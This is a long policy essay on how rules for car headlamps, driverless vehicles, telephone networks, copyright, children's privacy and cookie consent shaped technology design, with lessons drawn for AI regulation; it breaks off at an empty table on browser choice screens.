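In the 1930s, damp and dirt got into American headlamps and tarnished their reflectors, so a car a few years old lit the road poorly. Engineers solved the problem with the sealed beam, a single airtight unit containing the filament, reflector and lens. When the filament failed, the driver had to replace the whole lamp. Carmakers and state officials agreed on one size for 1940 models, a round lamp seven inches across. State laws made this lamp compulsory, and federal regulators kept the sealed-beam requirement when the federal lighting standard took effect in 1968.

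The sealed beam was an improvement, and a standard size meant any garage could stock a replacement. But the rule specified the lamp instead of how well it had to light the road. European manufacturers began using brighter halogen bulbs in 1962, and later put them in lamps shaped to fit the car's bodywork. US regulators approved other sealed lamps, including rectangular ones, but did not allow a headlamp with a replaceable bulb until 1983, after Ford had asked for one. Ford wanted lamps that sat flush with the body, partly because they reduced air resistance and saved fuel.

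The rules almost certainly caused the differences in headlamp design, because manufacturers sold the same car with different lamps in Europe and the United States. From 1967 the Citroën DS had glass-covered headlamps that turned with the steering, but the American version had neither feature. Mercedes-Benz also replaced its European lamps with sealed beams on the cars it sold in the United States.

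The effect on safety is less certain. Brighter lamps help drivers see pedestrians, but they can also dazzle oncoming traffic. Some of the newer lamps also grow dimmer with age, a problem the sealed beam had solved. Their plastic lenses turn cloudy in sunlight, and the American Automobile Association (AAA) found in 2018 that badly clouded ones gave only about a fifth as much light as new ones.

In the 2010s, the lighting standard again delayed a better lamp. An adaptive driving beam uses a camera to find other vehicles and dims only the part of the beam that would dazzle them. Audi was selling one in Europe by 2013. The US standard covered only an upper beam and a lower beam, and an adaptive beam is neither. In 2013, Toyota asked NHTSA to change the rule. Congress ordered the agency to act in 2021, and NHTSA allowed adaptive beams in February 2022. Even then, carmakers couldn't just switch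 on their European systems, because the American test was different.

This delay probably led to deaths, though no one seems to have counted them. In 2019 AAA found that with an oncoming car present, European adaptive beams lit the road up to 86% better than American low beams. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found that vehicles with headlamps it rated good had 23% fewer night-time pedestrian crashes than those with headlamps it rated poor. That study didn't test adaptive beams, but it shows that better lighting can prevent a substantial number of crashes.

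The sealed-beam requirement is gone, but other dated requirements remain. When NHTSA asked which of its standards were out of date, it received nearly forty comments, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Some cited lighting and brake requirements that new technology had made pointless. In June 2026 the agency published 14 rules to remove obsolete text.

### Cars without a steering wheel

US safety standards also assumed that every car had a human driver. They required a brake pedal for the driver's foot, for example, and mirrors and windscreen wipers so the driver could see. NHTSA acknowledges that its rules developed on this assumption, and that a vehicle no human will ever drive could have an entirely different architecture.

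NHTSA first changed the crash-protection standards. Its *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) revised rules that used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel". In a car without manual controls, the left front seat must now give its occupant as much protection as the right front passenger seat does. NHTSA estimated that leaving out the controls would save about $995 per vehicle. But the rule covered only vehicles with conventional forward-facing front seats, and it did not change the standards on brakes, mirrors and lights.

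Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, built a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals, travels equally well in both directions, and seats four passengers face to face. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and in 2022 Zoox declared that this one met the existing standards. NHTSA disagreed and investigated. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years, after which Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. In August 2025 the agency granted one that allowed demonstrations and free rides but not paid rides, according to Quartz (2026).

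Zoox could charge passengers only after it received a further exemption, from parts of eight standards. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption on the basis that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, and Zoox can deploy at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency also decides where and how the vehicles may operate as the technology matures.

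Other companies kept the old controls. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses conventional cars and so has not needed a similar exemption. It may have chosen them for reasons other than the rules, since adapting an existing car is also easier than building a new one. General Motors developed a vehicle without a steering wheel, the Origin, for its robotaxi company Cruise, and applied for an exemption in 2022. In July 2024 it abandoned the Origin for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt, telling shareholders that this would lower costs and remove the regulatory uncertainty caused by the Origin's unusual design.

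Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab as compliant, an approach Zoox had given up, and began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. In its record of the inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 Cybercabs and asks how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to them. If Tesla's reading of the standards is correct, it avoids the production cap that limits Zoox.

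The rules may change before the inquiry ends. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the wiper and defroster requirements for automated vehicles without manual controls. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles built only for driverless use (Vimal, 2026, *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*). On 3 December, IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reported that the agency had proposed changes to six standards and that its head expected final versions soon. Tesla's deadline to answer NHTSA's questions had passed on 30 October with no public result, and the company had started a service in Dallas and was planning another in Miami.

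None of these changes tests whether the software drives well. NHTSA wrote in its Zoox decision that it has no performance requirements for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and no authority to demand better driving as a condition of an exemption. The agency can consider, for example, whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Cathy Chase, who heads a road safety group, told Axios there was no evidence yet that the vehicles were safe.

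A steering wheel nobody uses probably does little for safety, so removing it is reasonable. The software matters much more for safety because it now does what a licensed driver used to do. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving. The old requirements may therefore be gone well before any exist for the software.

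### How far the car cases apply to AI

The European Commission has an AI rule that resembles Japan's weight bands. Its limit for companies that modify someone else's model is one third of the original's training compute, so in Ito and Sallee's terms it has a slope of one third. The Japanese result suggests that some companies will respond by starting from a larger model, at least when the larger model costs little more to run. Many open-weight models come in several sizes, so switching can be much easier than redesigning a car.

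The narrower companion chatbot laws are closer to the American truck definition. Removing a chatbot's unprompted emotional questions to escape Oregon's law may be as easy as raising an Outback slightly to qualify it as a truck.

The headlamp case shows the risk of approving a safe method and then requiring it. Like the sealed-beam rule, a mandate for readable chains of thought could begin by requiring the best design available. Toyota waited nine years for permission to use adaptive beams in the United States. Nine years before December 2026, the transformer was six months old. A rule based on the language models of that time would have described a design that almost no leading developer uses now.

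An exemption for equally safe designs would help, but getting one can be slow. Zoox first tried to certify its vehicle four years before it got permission to charge fares. AI developers release new models every few months, so most would probably keep the approved architecture, as General Motors kept the steering wheel, or argue, as Tesla did, that the rule didn't apply to them.

These effects will be much harder to measure in AI. Ito and Sallee knew the official weight of every car model, and the 110 kg they detected is less than a tenth of a typical small car's weight. Epoch AI's rougher estimates of training compute, which it infers from benchmark scores, are too imprecise to show a change proportionally ten times as large. NHTSA can also buy and crash-test cars, and US officials record the vehicles involved in every fatal accident. AI developers keep most of their training records private,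 and there is no comparable record of the harm each model has caused. If a law leads a company to drop an unusual architecture before training a model with it, outsiders may never learn that the design existed.

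## What did telephone rules do to networks and devices?

Unlike a car, a telephone works only as part of a network that many companies and customers share. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, therefore had to decide which devices people could connect and which duties applied to new kinds of call. Some of its decisions opened the network to inventions nobody had planned for, and others favoured one design over another.

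### From a ban on outside devices to a standard socket

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the US telephone system and owned the telephones in its customers' homes. Its tariff, the list of prices and conditions it filed with the FCC, banned customers from attaching anything "not furnished by the telephone company". The ban applied even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that customers could use their telephones in any reasonable way that helped them without harming the public. AT&T rewrote the tariff but kept banning devices that linked its network to another system.

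One such device was the Carterfone, which let someone on a telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. An operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T had argued that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement to the network that made their products obsolete. The FCC replied that telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards for attached devices and revise them as the network changed. Owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

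AT&T responded by requiring a protective coupler, which only its own staff could install, between the line and a customer's equipment. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* describes the effect on modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines. Customers paid $2 to $4 a month for the coupler, had to dial every call by hand, and couldn't leave their modems to answer calls unattended. AT&T's own modems could dial and answer automatically. Other manufacturers had to re-engineer their modems to work with the coupler.

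AT&T said the couplers protected its network and its workers, but the evidence for this was weak. Military bases had connected their own equipment without couplers for years, apparently without trouble. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* reports that state regulators studied 1,523 equipment problems and concluded in 1973 that customers' equipment had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later, the FCC found no statistically meaningful difference in the data between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

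In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration scheme, now Part 68 of its rules, which replaced the couplers after court challenges failed in 1977. A manufacturer tests a device against published limits and registers it, and the customer can then plug it into the wall. The limits cover what the device does to the line. It must not, for example, put a dangerous voltage on the wires, send a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls, or interfere with billing. The rules also standardised the plug and socket and required AT&T to certify its own products.

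Part 68 let manufacturers decide what a device was for. An answering machine and a modem had to meet the same kind of electrical limits as a telephone, so nobody at AT&T or the FCC had to judge whether people needed them. Modem makers could now add functions the couplers had blocked. The Hayes Smartmodem of 1981 plugged into the wall socket and let a computer dial and answer calls by itself. Cybertelecom (2016) credits the opening of the network with making room for modems, fax machines and answering machines, and calls it a precondition of the internet.

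Sales figures are weaker evidence of the rule's effect. Annual sales of cordless telephones rose from about 4 million in 1985 to 9 million in 1992, according to former FCC chairman Reed Hundt, quoted in the IT Law Wiki. But falling electronics prices and the government's 1984 breakup of AT&T may also have contributed. The modem is better evidence, because the coupler rules had blocked specific functions that manufacturers already knew how to build.

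### Internet calls that didn't count as telephone calls

By the early 2000s, companies were selling telephone service over the internet. Some customers who dialled 911, the US emergency number, could not reach an emergency operator. In the FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005), the commissioners required providers of "interconnected" internet calling to connect these calls and pass on the address the customer had registered. A service was interconnected if it met four conditions:

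- It carried two-way voice in real time.
- It needed a broadband connection.
- It needed internet-compatible equipment.
- It let users both receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and make calls to it.

The FCC reasoned that people would expect 911 to work on a service that did nearly everything a telephone did. The fourth condition excluded several designs. In the table, "ordinary phones" means phones on the public network.

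| Internet voice service | Can call ordinary phones | Can receive calls from them | Covered in 2005 | Covered after the 2019 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for a home telephone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outgoing calls only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Incoming calls only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Calls between users of the same app | No | No | No | No |
| Voice chat in a game | No | No | No | No |

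It made some sense to exclude apps that only connect their own users, who had less reason to expect 911 to work, but much less sense to exclude a service that could call almost any telephone in the country. Someone reporting a fire needs to make a call, and needs to receive one only if the operator has to call back.

Telecoms lawyers and consultants called this gap the "Skype loophole". Cloud Communications' *FCC regulation of One-Way Interconnected VoIP Services* explains that one-way services largely escaped FCC regulation. Skype had begun selling outgoing calls in 2004, before the definition existed, so the rule didn't cause the one-way design, though it may have given companies a reason to keep it. In 2005 the FCC used the same definition to extend wiretap duties to internet calling, so a company that combined incoming and outgoing calls in one service could take on several sets of duties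 at once.

The FCC asked for comments on wider coverage in 2005 and 2011 but didn't change the definition until 2019. A Colorado emergency-call authority had warned that companies might make services outgoing-only to avoid the cost of 911. In the FCC's *Implementing Kari’s Law and Section 506 of RAY BAUM’S Act* (2019), the commissioners agreed and extended the 911 duties to outgoing-only services, giving them two years to comply. They kept the old definition for other purposes, so a one-way design can still avoid some duties. They cited no company that had chosen the design for this reason, so the case is good evidence of a loophole but weak evidence that companies deliberately used it.

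The same order dealt with telephone systems in hotels and offices, many of which made callers dial 9 for an outside line before they could reach 911. In 2013 a man killed his estranged wife, Kari Hunt, in a Texas motel room. Her nine-year-old daughter dialled 911 four times, but the calls never went through because she didn't know to dial 9 first. In 2018 Congress passed Kari's Law, which requires new systems to let callers reach 911 without dialling any other digit first. The law doesn't say how the system must route the call. It applies only to systems made, sold or installed after 16 February 2020, so an older motel system can lawfully still require the 9.

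### How emergency rules helped bring GPS to phones

Emergency operators can't look up a mobile phone's address, so in 1996 the FCC told mobile carriers to find a way to locate callers. A network-based method might compare the times at which the phone's signal reaches several towers. In a handset-based method, the phone works out its own position, usually from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites.

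The 1996 rule required carriers to locate all 911 callers in an area from 1 October 2001, but didn't name a method. No carrier could replace every customer's phone by then. The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) acknowledges that the rule in practice allowed only network-based methods. The FCC changed the rule to let carriers introduce GPS phones gradually, and set tighter accuracy limits for those phones to make up for the delay.

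| Method | Accuracy for 67% of calls | Accuracy for 95% of calls | Pace of introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-based | 100 metres | 300 metres | All callers within 18 months of an emergency centre's request |
| Handset-based | 50 metres | 150 metres | 95% of new digital phones by October 2002 |

A circle with a 50-metre radius has a quarter of the area of one with a 100-metre radius, so rescuers have much less ground to search. But the two-tier limits gave carriers no reason to choose GPS, because they made it harder for a GPS system to comply than for a network system. GPS benefited from the general duty to locate callers and the permission to introduce new phones over time.

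Companies saw a business opportunity. In 2000 the chipmaker Qualcomm agreed to buy SnapTrack, a start-up with technology for putting GPS in phones, for $1 billion. Qualcomm (2000) presented the purchase as a way to meet the FCC's requirement and to sell commercial location services. A year later Qualcomm (2001) said that more than 30 US carriers had filed for a handset-based method, though it was advertising its own chips at the time. Turetzky, in *Putting GPS in smartphones*, recalls that SnapTrack and two other start-ups had to persuade carriers and the FCC that GPS could provide better accuracy than the industry was leaning towards.

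In *The Smartphone Revolution*, the GPS engineer van Diggelen (2009) calls the emergency rules "the catalyst" for GPS in phones. But at first only two types of network adopted it, and both kept their clocks synchronised with GPS time. A phone that knows the exact time can search for the weak satellite signals much faster. Networks using GSM, the world's most common standard, didn't have this precise timing, and their carriers initially favoured other ways of locating phones. No GSM smartphones had GPS in 1999, and fewer than ten models had it in 2004, but 228 did by 2009. By then, chips could search for many possible signals at once, and adding GPS to a phone cost only a few dollars.

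Other evidence also suggests that engineering and cost shaped carriers' choices. The FCC (2005) told Congress that the best method for a small carrier depended on its radio system, how many towers it had and the local terrain. Of the ten small carriers known to be locating callers accurately, six used handset-based methods and four used network-based ones. The FCC had also fully or partly granted 175 of 184 requests for relief from its deadlines, which left many small carriers under less pressure than the rule suggests.

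The rule probably brought GPS phones to market some years earlier and helped pay for the first generation of chips, but it is a less convincing explanation for the phones' later spread. The EU didn't require smartphones to use satellite positioning for emergency calls until 2022, long after most of them had it. In the United States, Fierce Network's *FCC mandates stricter phone location requirements for E911* (2011) reports an FCC estimate that 85% of mobile users would have GPS-capable devices by 2018 even without that year's new rules.

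In *Interconnected VoIP Service; Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2011), the FCC noted that carriers were increasingly combining the two methods. It decided to phase out the looser network-based limits and immediately required new networks to meet the tighter ones, whatever technology they used. This removed the less accurate method's advantage.

More accurate caller locations probably saved lives. The FCC cited evidence that reaching a cardiac arrest patient three minutes sooner makes survival almost four times as likely. But carriers had to prove their accuracy only outdoors, where GPS works best, so a system could pass the test and still send an ambulance to the wrong building. In 2015, the FCC added measures for locating indoor callers.

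### A wiretap requirement that created a target

As telephone companies moved to digital equipment in the early 1990s, police feared they would lose the ability to tap calls. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires carriers to be able to isolate a particular customer's communications and deliver them to the government when the law authorises it. CALEA doesn't let police or intelligence agencies dictate equipment design, so in that sense it is technology-neutral. But every carrier's network must be able to copy a customer's calls secretly, and an intruder who takes control of that function can copy them too.

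In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on the interception function in Vodafone's telephone exchanges and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The supplier, Ericsson, had built the function for lawful wiretaps, but Vodafone Greece had not bought the software for managing it.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to Chinese intelligence, broke into at least nine US telecommunications networks. According to American Action Forum's *FCC May Be Overstepping on Cybersecurity*, the group collected call records, unencrypted texts and call audio, and got into the wiretap systems that carriers must have under CALEA. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in November 2024 that the intruders had copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Such information could show a foreign government which of its agents the United States was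 watching.

These official statements don't say that Salt Typhoon got in through the wiretap systems. US and allied agencies said in August 2025 that the group had mostly exploited known flaws in routers and similar equipment. Carriers also keep call records for their own purposes, so the group could have stolen those even without CALEA. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the law required carriers to maintain an especially valuable target inside networks they didn't secure well enough. It is unknown whether the wiretaps have prevented more harm than this requirement has caused, because nobody has published a comparison.

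In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. After a change of administration, the FCC (2025) rescinded the ruling in November as "unlawful and ineffective", saying that carriers had strengthened their security since the attacks. TechSpot reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr believed the ruling had stretched a law about interception into a general cybersecurity statute. Carriers must still maintain the interception function and restrict its use to lawful requests.

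The intrusions also made some services outside the law look safer. CISA advised people at high risk to use apps with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. The 911 and wiretap rules had largely not covered apps that connect only their own users. This left those users worse off in emergencies, but Salt Typhoon could read much less of what they sent if the app was encrypted.

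### Europe's rule against favouring a technology

EU telecoms law took a more general approach in 2002. The Framework Directive required national regulators to take the utmost account of the desirability of technologically neutral regulation, which should neither impose nor favour a particular technology. Legislators expected competition to decide which networks succeeded. They later included the principle of technological neutrality in other laws, including the AI Act.

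An older law conflicted with the EU's principle of technological neutrality. Since 1987, EU countries had reserved a valuable band of radio frequencies for GSM. A common standard let people use the same phone on many European networks and gave manufacturers a large market. But the reservation also kept carriers from using those frequencies for newer 3G networks until the EU opened the band to them in 2009, seven years after neutrality became its official principle.

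The neutrality principle has lasted in law, and the framework adapted fairly well as customers moved from fixed telephones to mobile broadband and internet calls. But governments' commitment to the principle has weakened. The EU's 2018 telecoms code promotes "very high capacity" networks, which it defines as fibre networks or any that perform as well. In 2024 the European Commission suggested switching off the old copper networks by 2030. Both policies may be sensible, but they show that legislators give up neutrality when they want a particular kind of network.

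### Does AI have a socket?

Telephone rules worked best when they set conditions at an interface, the point where two systems meet, and let engineers change what was on either side. Part 68 did this for the wall socket, and Kari's Law does it for what a caller has to dial. The coupler requirement and the 1996 location deadline restricted design choices, while CALEA required a risky function inside the network. An interface rule can still become outdated, as the GSM reservation did, so regulators have to be able to revise it.

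The connection between an agent and the outside systems it uses is AI's closest equivalent to a telephone socket. A bank could require every payment instruction from an agent to identify the customer, stay within a spending limit and remain cancellable for an hour. The bank could check this whether the agent ran on one large model, a team of small ones or a model that kept learning. Developers already share some formats for such connections, including the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024. It describes how a model and a tool exchange messages, but following it doesn't make an agent safe.

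Part 68 addressed an easier problem, because a device could harm the network only through electrical signals that engineers could measure, whereas a chatbot can harm someone through the meaning of its words. A message that encourages a lonely teenager to avoid friends may look much like good advice to any technical filter. Interface rules also do little about a model with public weights, since whoever runs it can choose what to connect it to. They are therefore most promising for agents that spend money, change records or control machines, and much less promising for companion chatbots or models with dangerous knowledge.

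Even for agents, regulators would have to be careful about what they required at the connection. A law that made every agent obey a government emergency stop command could limit the damage from a faulty agent, but a hacker who stole the command could shut down every hospital and power company that needed agents to operate.

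## What did platform rules do to online services?

Online services can change their design with a software update, while a telephone company may need years to change its network. Their operators have therefore adapted quickly to the exact wording of platform rules, sometimes by rebuilding a whole system and sometimes by adding a single screen. There are examples in copyright, children's privacy, data protection and competition law.

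### File sharing without a central index

US copyright law can hold a company responsible for helping others copy illegally. The Supreme Court limited this responsibility in 1984, after film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that selling copying equipment was lawful if it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use, so Sony won.

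Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music files from each other's computers. The files never passed through Napster's servers, but the company kept a central index of their names. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster could be liable if it knew of specific infringing files and failed to act. The index let Napster find and block those files. Napster couldn't comply with the resulting court order, and it shut down.

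Other programmers had already started to remove the index. Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and a few months later two programmers wrote Gnutella, which did the same job without Napster's legal weak points. According to Giblin (2012), in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities*, they took two weeks. Each Gnutella search passed from user to user, so every new user added traffic that the others had to carry. The network eventually crashed and stayed down for more than a month. FastTrack, a commercial system, compromised by making the users with the fastest computers and connections index everyone else's files.

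| Service | Where a search went | Technical result | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | The company's own index | Worked well, because the company could add servers | Lost on appeal in 2001 |
| Morpheus, using Gnutella | From user to user | The early network collapsed under its own traffic | Won on appeal in 2004, lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 |
| Grokster, using FastTrack | The best-equipped users' computers | Coped with very heavy use | Same as Morpheus |

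The new designs succeeded in the appeals court, which held that to be liable, a company had to know of specific infringement while it could still do something about it. The designs kept companies from having that knowledge in time. A service called Aimster encrypted its users' exchanges so that it couldn't see what they copied, but a different appeals court treated the encryption as deliberate blindness.

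In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court shifted its focus from architecture to intent. It ruled that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster and the maker of Morpheus had both courted former Napster users, neither had tried to build a filter, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased.

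Copyright law probably caused much of this redesign, because engineers gave up an efficient index that had made Napster liable. Decentralised networks also saved money on servers, so the law wasn't the only reason. The redesign did nothing to reduce illegal copying, and the ruling against Grokster apparently didn't either. Giblin reports that SourceForge, a site for open-source software, listed 2,180 file-sharing projects in October 2007 and 3,502 in December 2008. These figures count projects, not users, and SourceForge may have been growing. But they fit Giblin's explanation that the law was based on the assumption that only a few identifiable companies could supply tools for mass copying.

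### A separate antenna for every customer

Copyright owners also control public performances of their work, including transmissions to the public. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that a cable company's remote recording service did not perform programmes publicly, because each transmission went to one subscriber from that subscriber's own copy. Ginsburg (2013), a law professor at Columbia University, recalls seeing the decision as a roadmap for services that wanted to avoid the performance right.

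Aereo, a start-up that streamed broadcast television over the internet, took that route. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned that person one of thousands of dime-sized antennas, saved a separate copy, and began streaming it a few seconds later. If 10,000 people watched the same football match, Aereo needed 10,000 antennas and 10,000 copies. A single antenna could have served them all. A dissenting appeals judge saw no sound technological reason for using so many, and the earlier ruling is the best explanation for the design.

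Two lower courts declined to stop Aereo. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed those decisions by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014). The justices asked why a subscriber would care whether a programme came through a large shared antenna or a small personal one. Aereo was much like a cable company to viewers and broadcasters, and Congress had amended the law in 1976 to cover cable companies. The New York Times quoted Aereo's founder, Chet Kanojia, as saying the decision meant that "how the technology works does not matter". Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November.

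The justices in Aereo could disregard the antennas because the statute describes an effect, transmitting a performance "to the public", and covers "any device or process" that produces it. This wording lets a judge ask whether two different machines have the same effect, which a numerical limit does not. Nvidia's A800 chip technically complied with the first US export limit, so officials had to write a new rule to control it. The European Commission's power to classify an AI model by its capabilities allows a judgement like the one in Aereo, but the 10^26 FLOP definition in the three state frontier laws does not.

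This flexibility makes the law harder to predict. Aereo had won two court rulings before the one that ended its business, and the Court declined to say how its reasoning applied to cloud storage. Judges also sometimes let the technical details decide a case. In 1968 and 1974 the Court held that early cable systems did not "perform" the programmes they carried, and broadcasters had to wait for Congress to change the law. Justice Scalia, dissenting in Aereo, argued that closing loopholes was still a job for Congress.

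### Two readings of the Betamax rule

On one reading, the Betamax rule protects new designs. Lyons (2025), in *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership*, calls it a blueprint for allowing technologies that people can use for good or ill and acting only against actual harm. Lyons uses it to argue against laws such as Colorado's, which require AI developers to guard against bias as they build their models. Justice Breyer gave a similar defence in Grokster, arguing that the rule's clarity lets inventors know in advance that they won't face huge damages, and that the rule allows for uses nobody has thought of yet. The home-video rental business, for example, did not feature in the Betamax decision.

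The rule also spared Sony from redesigning its product. Giblin notes that the appeals court in the Aimster case said Sony could have greatly reduced infringement by removing the fast-forward function. The Supreme Court had not held Sony liable for keeping it.

Critics see the same freedom as a gap in responsibility, because a company can know that customers misuse its product and have a cheap way to reduce the misuse, yet have no legal duty to act. In Grokster, Justice Ginsburg wanted better evidence of lawful use, since people overwhelmingly used the software to infringe copyright. Justice Breyer thought about 10% lawful material was enough if lawful uses were likely to grow, because only about 9% of recording in the Betamax case had been authorised.

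The gap widened in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* by nine votes to none (SCOTUSblog, 2026). Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of infringement over two years. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Court held that Cox was not liable because it had neither encouraged infringement nor tailored its service to it. Ochoa objects that the maker of a video recorder has no contact with the buyer after the sale, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn which accounts infringe.

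AI developers may benefit too. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) concludes that the developer of a general-purpose tool should not be liable for users' infringement merely because it knows some of them infringe. This favours general-purpose models, which have many lawful uses, over tools with a single risky function. The EU AI Act, by contrast, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models.

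The protective reading makes most sense for a product that leaves its maker's control, such as a video recorder or a model with public weights. It is less convincing for a hosted chatbot, whose operator can see and refuse requests. The Betamax rule also covers only copyright, so it is no defence against design-defect claims like those that preceded Character.AI's redesign for teenagers.

### A birth date and a "made for kids" label

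The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires US online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that actually know a user is under 13. Many general-audience services responded by banning children under 13 and asking for a date of birth at sign-up.

A child can get past the form by typing an earlier birth year. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55% of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped set it up. The form lets the company claim it didn't know the user's age. A false birth year can also leave the child less protected, because the service treats them as older.

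YouTube relied on a similar claim for years. Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement Against Google* describes a presentation to toy brands that described YouTube as "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11". At the same time, YouTube was telling content providers that it had no users under 13. Fairplay, a campaign group that had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate, notes in *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that YouTube's terms of service also said the site wasn't for children.

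The 2019 settlement required YouTube to build a system that lets channel owners identify videos aimed at children, according to Collins in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*. Since January 2020, the "made for kids" label has turned off personalised advertising, comments and several other features. The restrictions depend on the video rather than the viewer's age, so an adult who plays nursery rhymes loses these features, while a nine-year-old who watches a general gaming channel on a parent's account can still get personalised advertising.

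The system also depends on channels labelling their videos honestly, though a label can cost them money. Disney later agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC alleged that the company had mislabelled children's videos, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement*.

To measure the effects, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, compared children's channels with others among 5,066 top American YouTube channels, before and after the change. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* gives these results for the children's channels, relative to the others:

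| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Amount of content produced | Down 18% |
| Share of content that was original | Down 9% |
| Manual captioning | Down 28% |
| Viewers' ratings | Down 9% |
| Views | Down 20% |

Creators also moved towards content outside the label, and the largest children's channels gained a greater share of production and viewing. The fall in views may overstate how much less children watched, because some children could have switched to channels in the comparison group. Suppose each group starts with 100 views and ten move from children's channels to the comparison group. Children's channels then have 90 views, 18% fewer than the comparison group's 110, although total viewing hasn't changed.

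The settlement clearly changed YouTube's design, and the site probably collects less data from children who watch labelled videos. Those children also seem to have fewer and lower-quality videos to choose from. The figures for content and viewing don't show which effect matters more.

### How consent became a banner

Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a visitor's browser. In 2009 the EU amended its ePrivacy Directive to require consent before a site stores or reads cookies it doesn't strictly need. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has required that consent be informed, specific and freely given. Neither law requires a banner, and a site could comply by not tracking its visitors. But tracking earns advertising money, so most sites kept it and added a banner asking for permission.

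Small differences in a consent banner's design have large effects on what people agree to. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that if sites left every option unticked and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party tracking. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues found, in an experiment with 40 people, that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. They also found that only about 12% of the banners they examined on popular British sites met minimum legal requirements.

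Regulators therefore had to start regulating the design of consent requests. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. Google began adding a "reject all" button in Europe that spring.

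In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader reform. Sites would have to let visitors refuse in one click, and could not ask again for six months after a refusal. They would not need consent for some low-risk purposes, such as counting their own visitors. Browsers would eventually send each user's choice to websites automatically, and most sites would have to respect it. News publishers would be exempt from respecting this signal, a considerable gap because many of them depend on advertising. The signal would work more like the telephone socket, because one requirement at the connection would replace thousands of differently designed banners.

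### Browser choice screens and missing features

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest platforms. Since 7 March 2024, it has required Apple and Google to ask European phone users to choose a browser instead of leaving them with a preset one. Google added its browser choice screen to comply, according to Google's *The choice screens*.

The two companies implemented the duty differently. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. The last row of the table gives its estimates from the 15th month onwards.

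| | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
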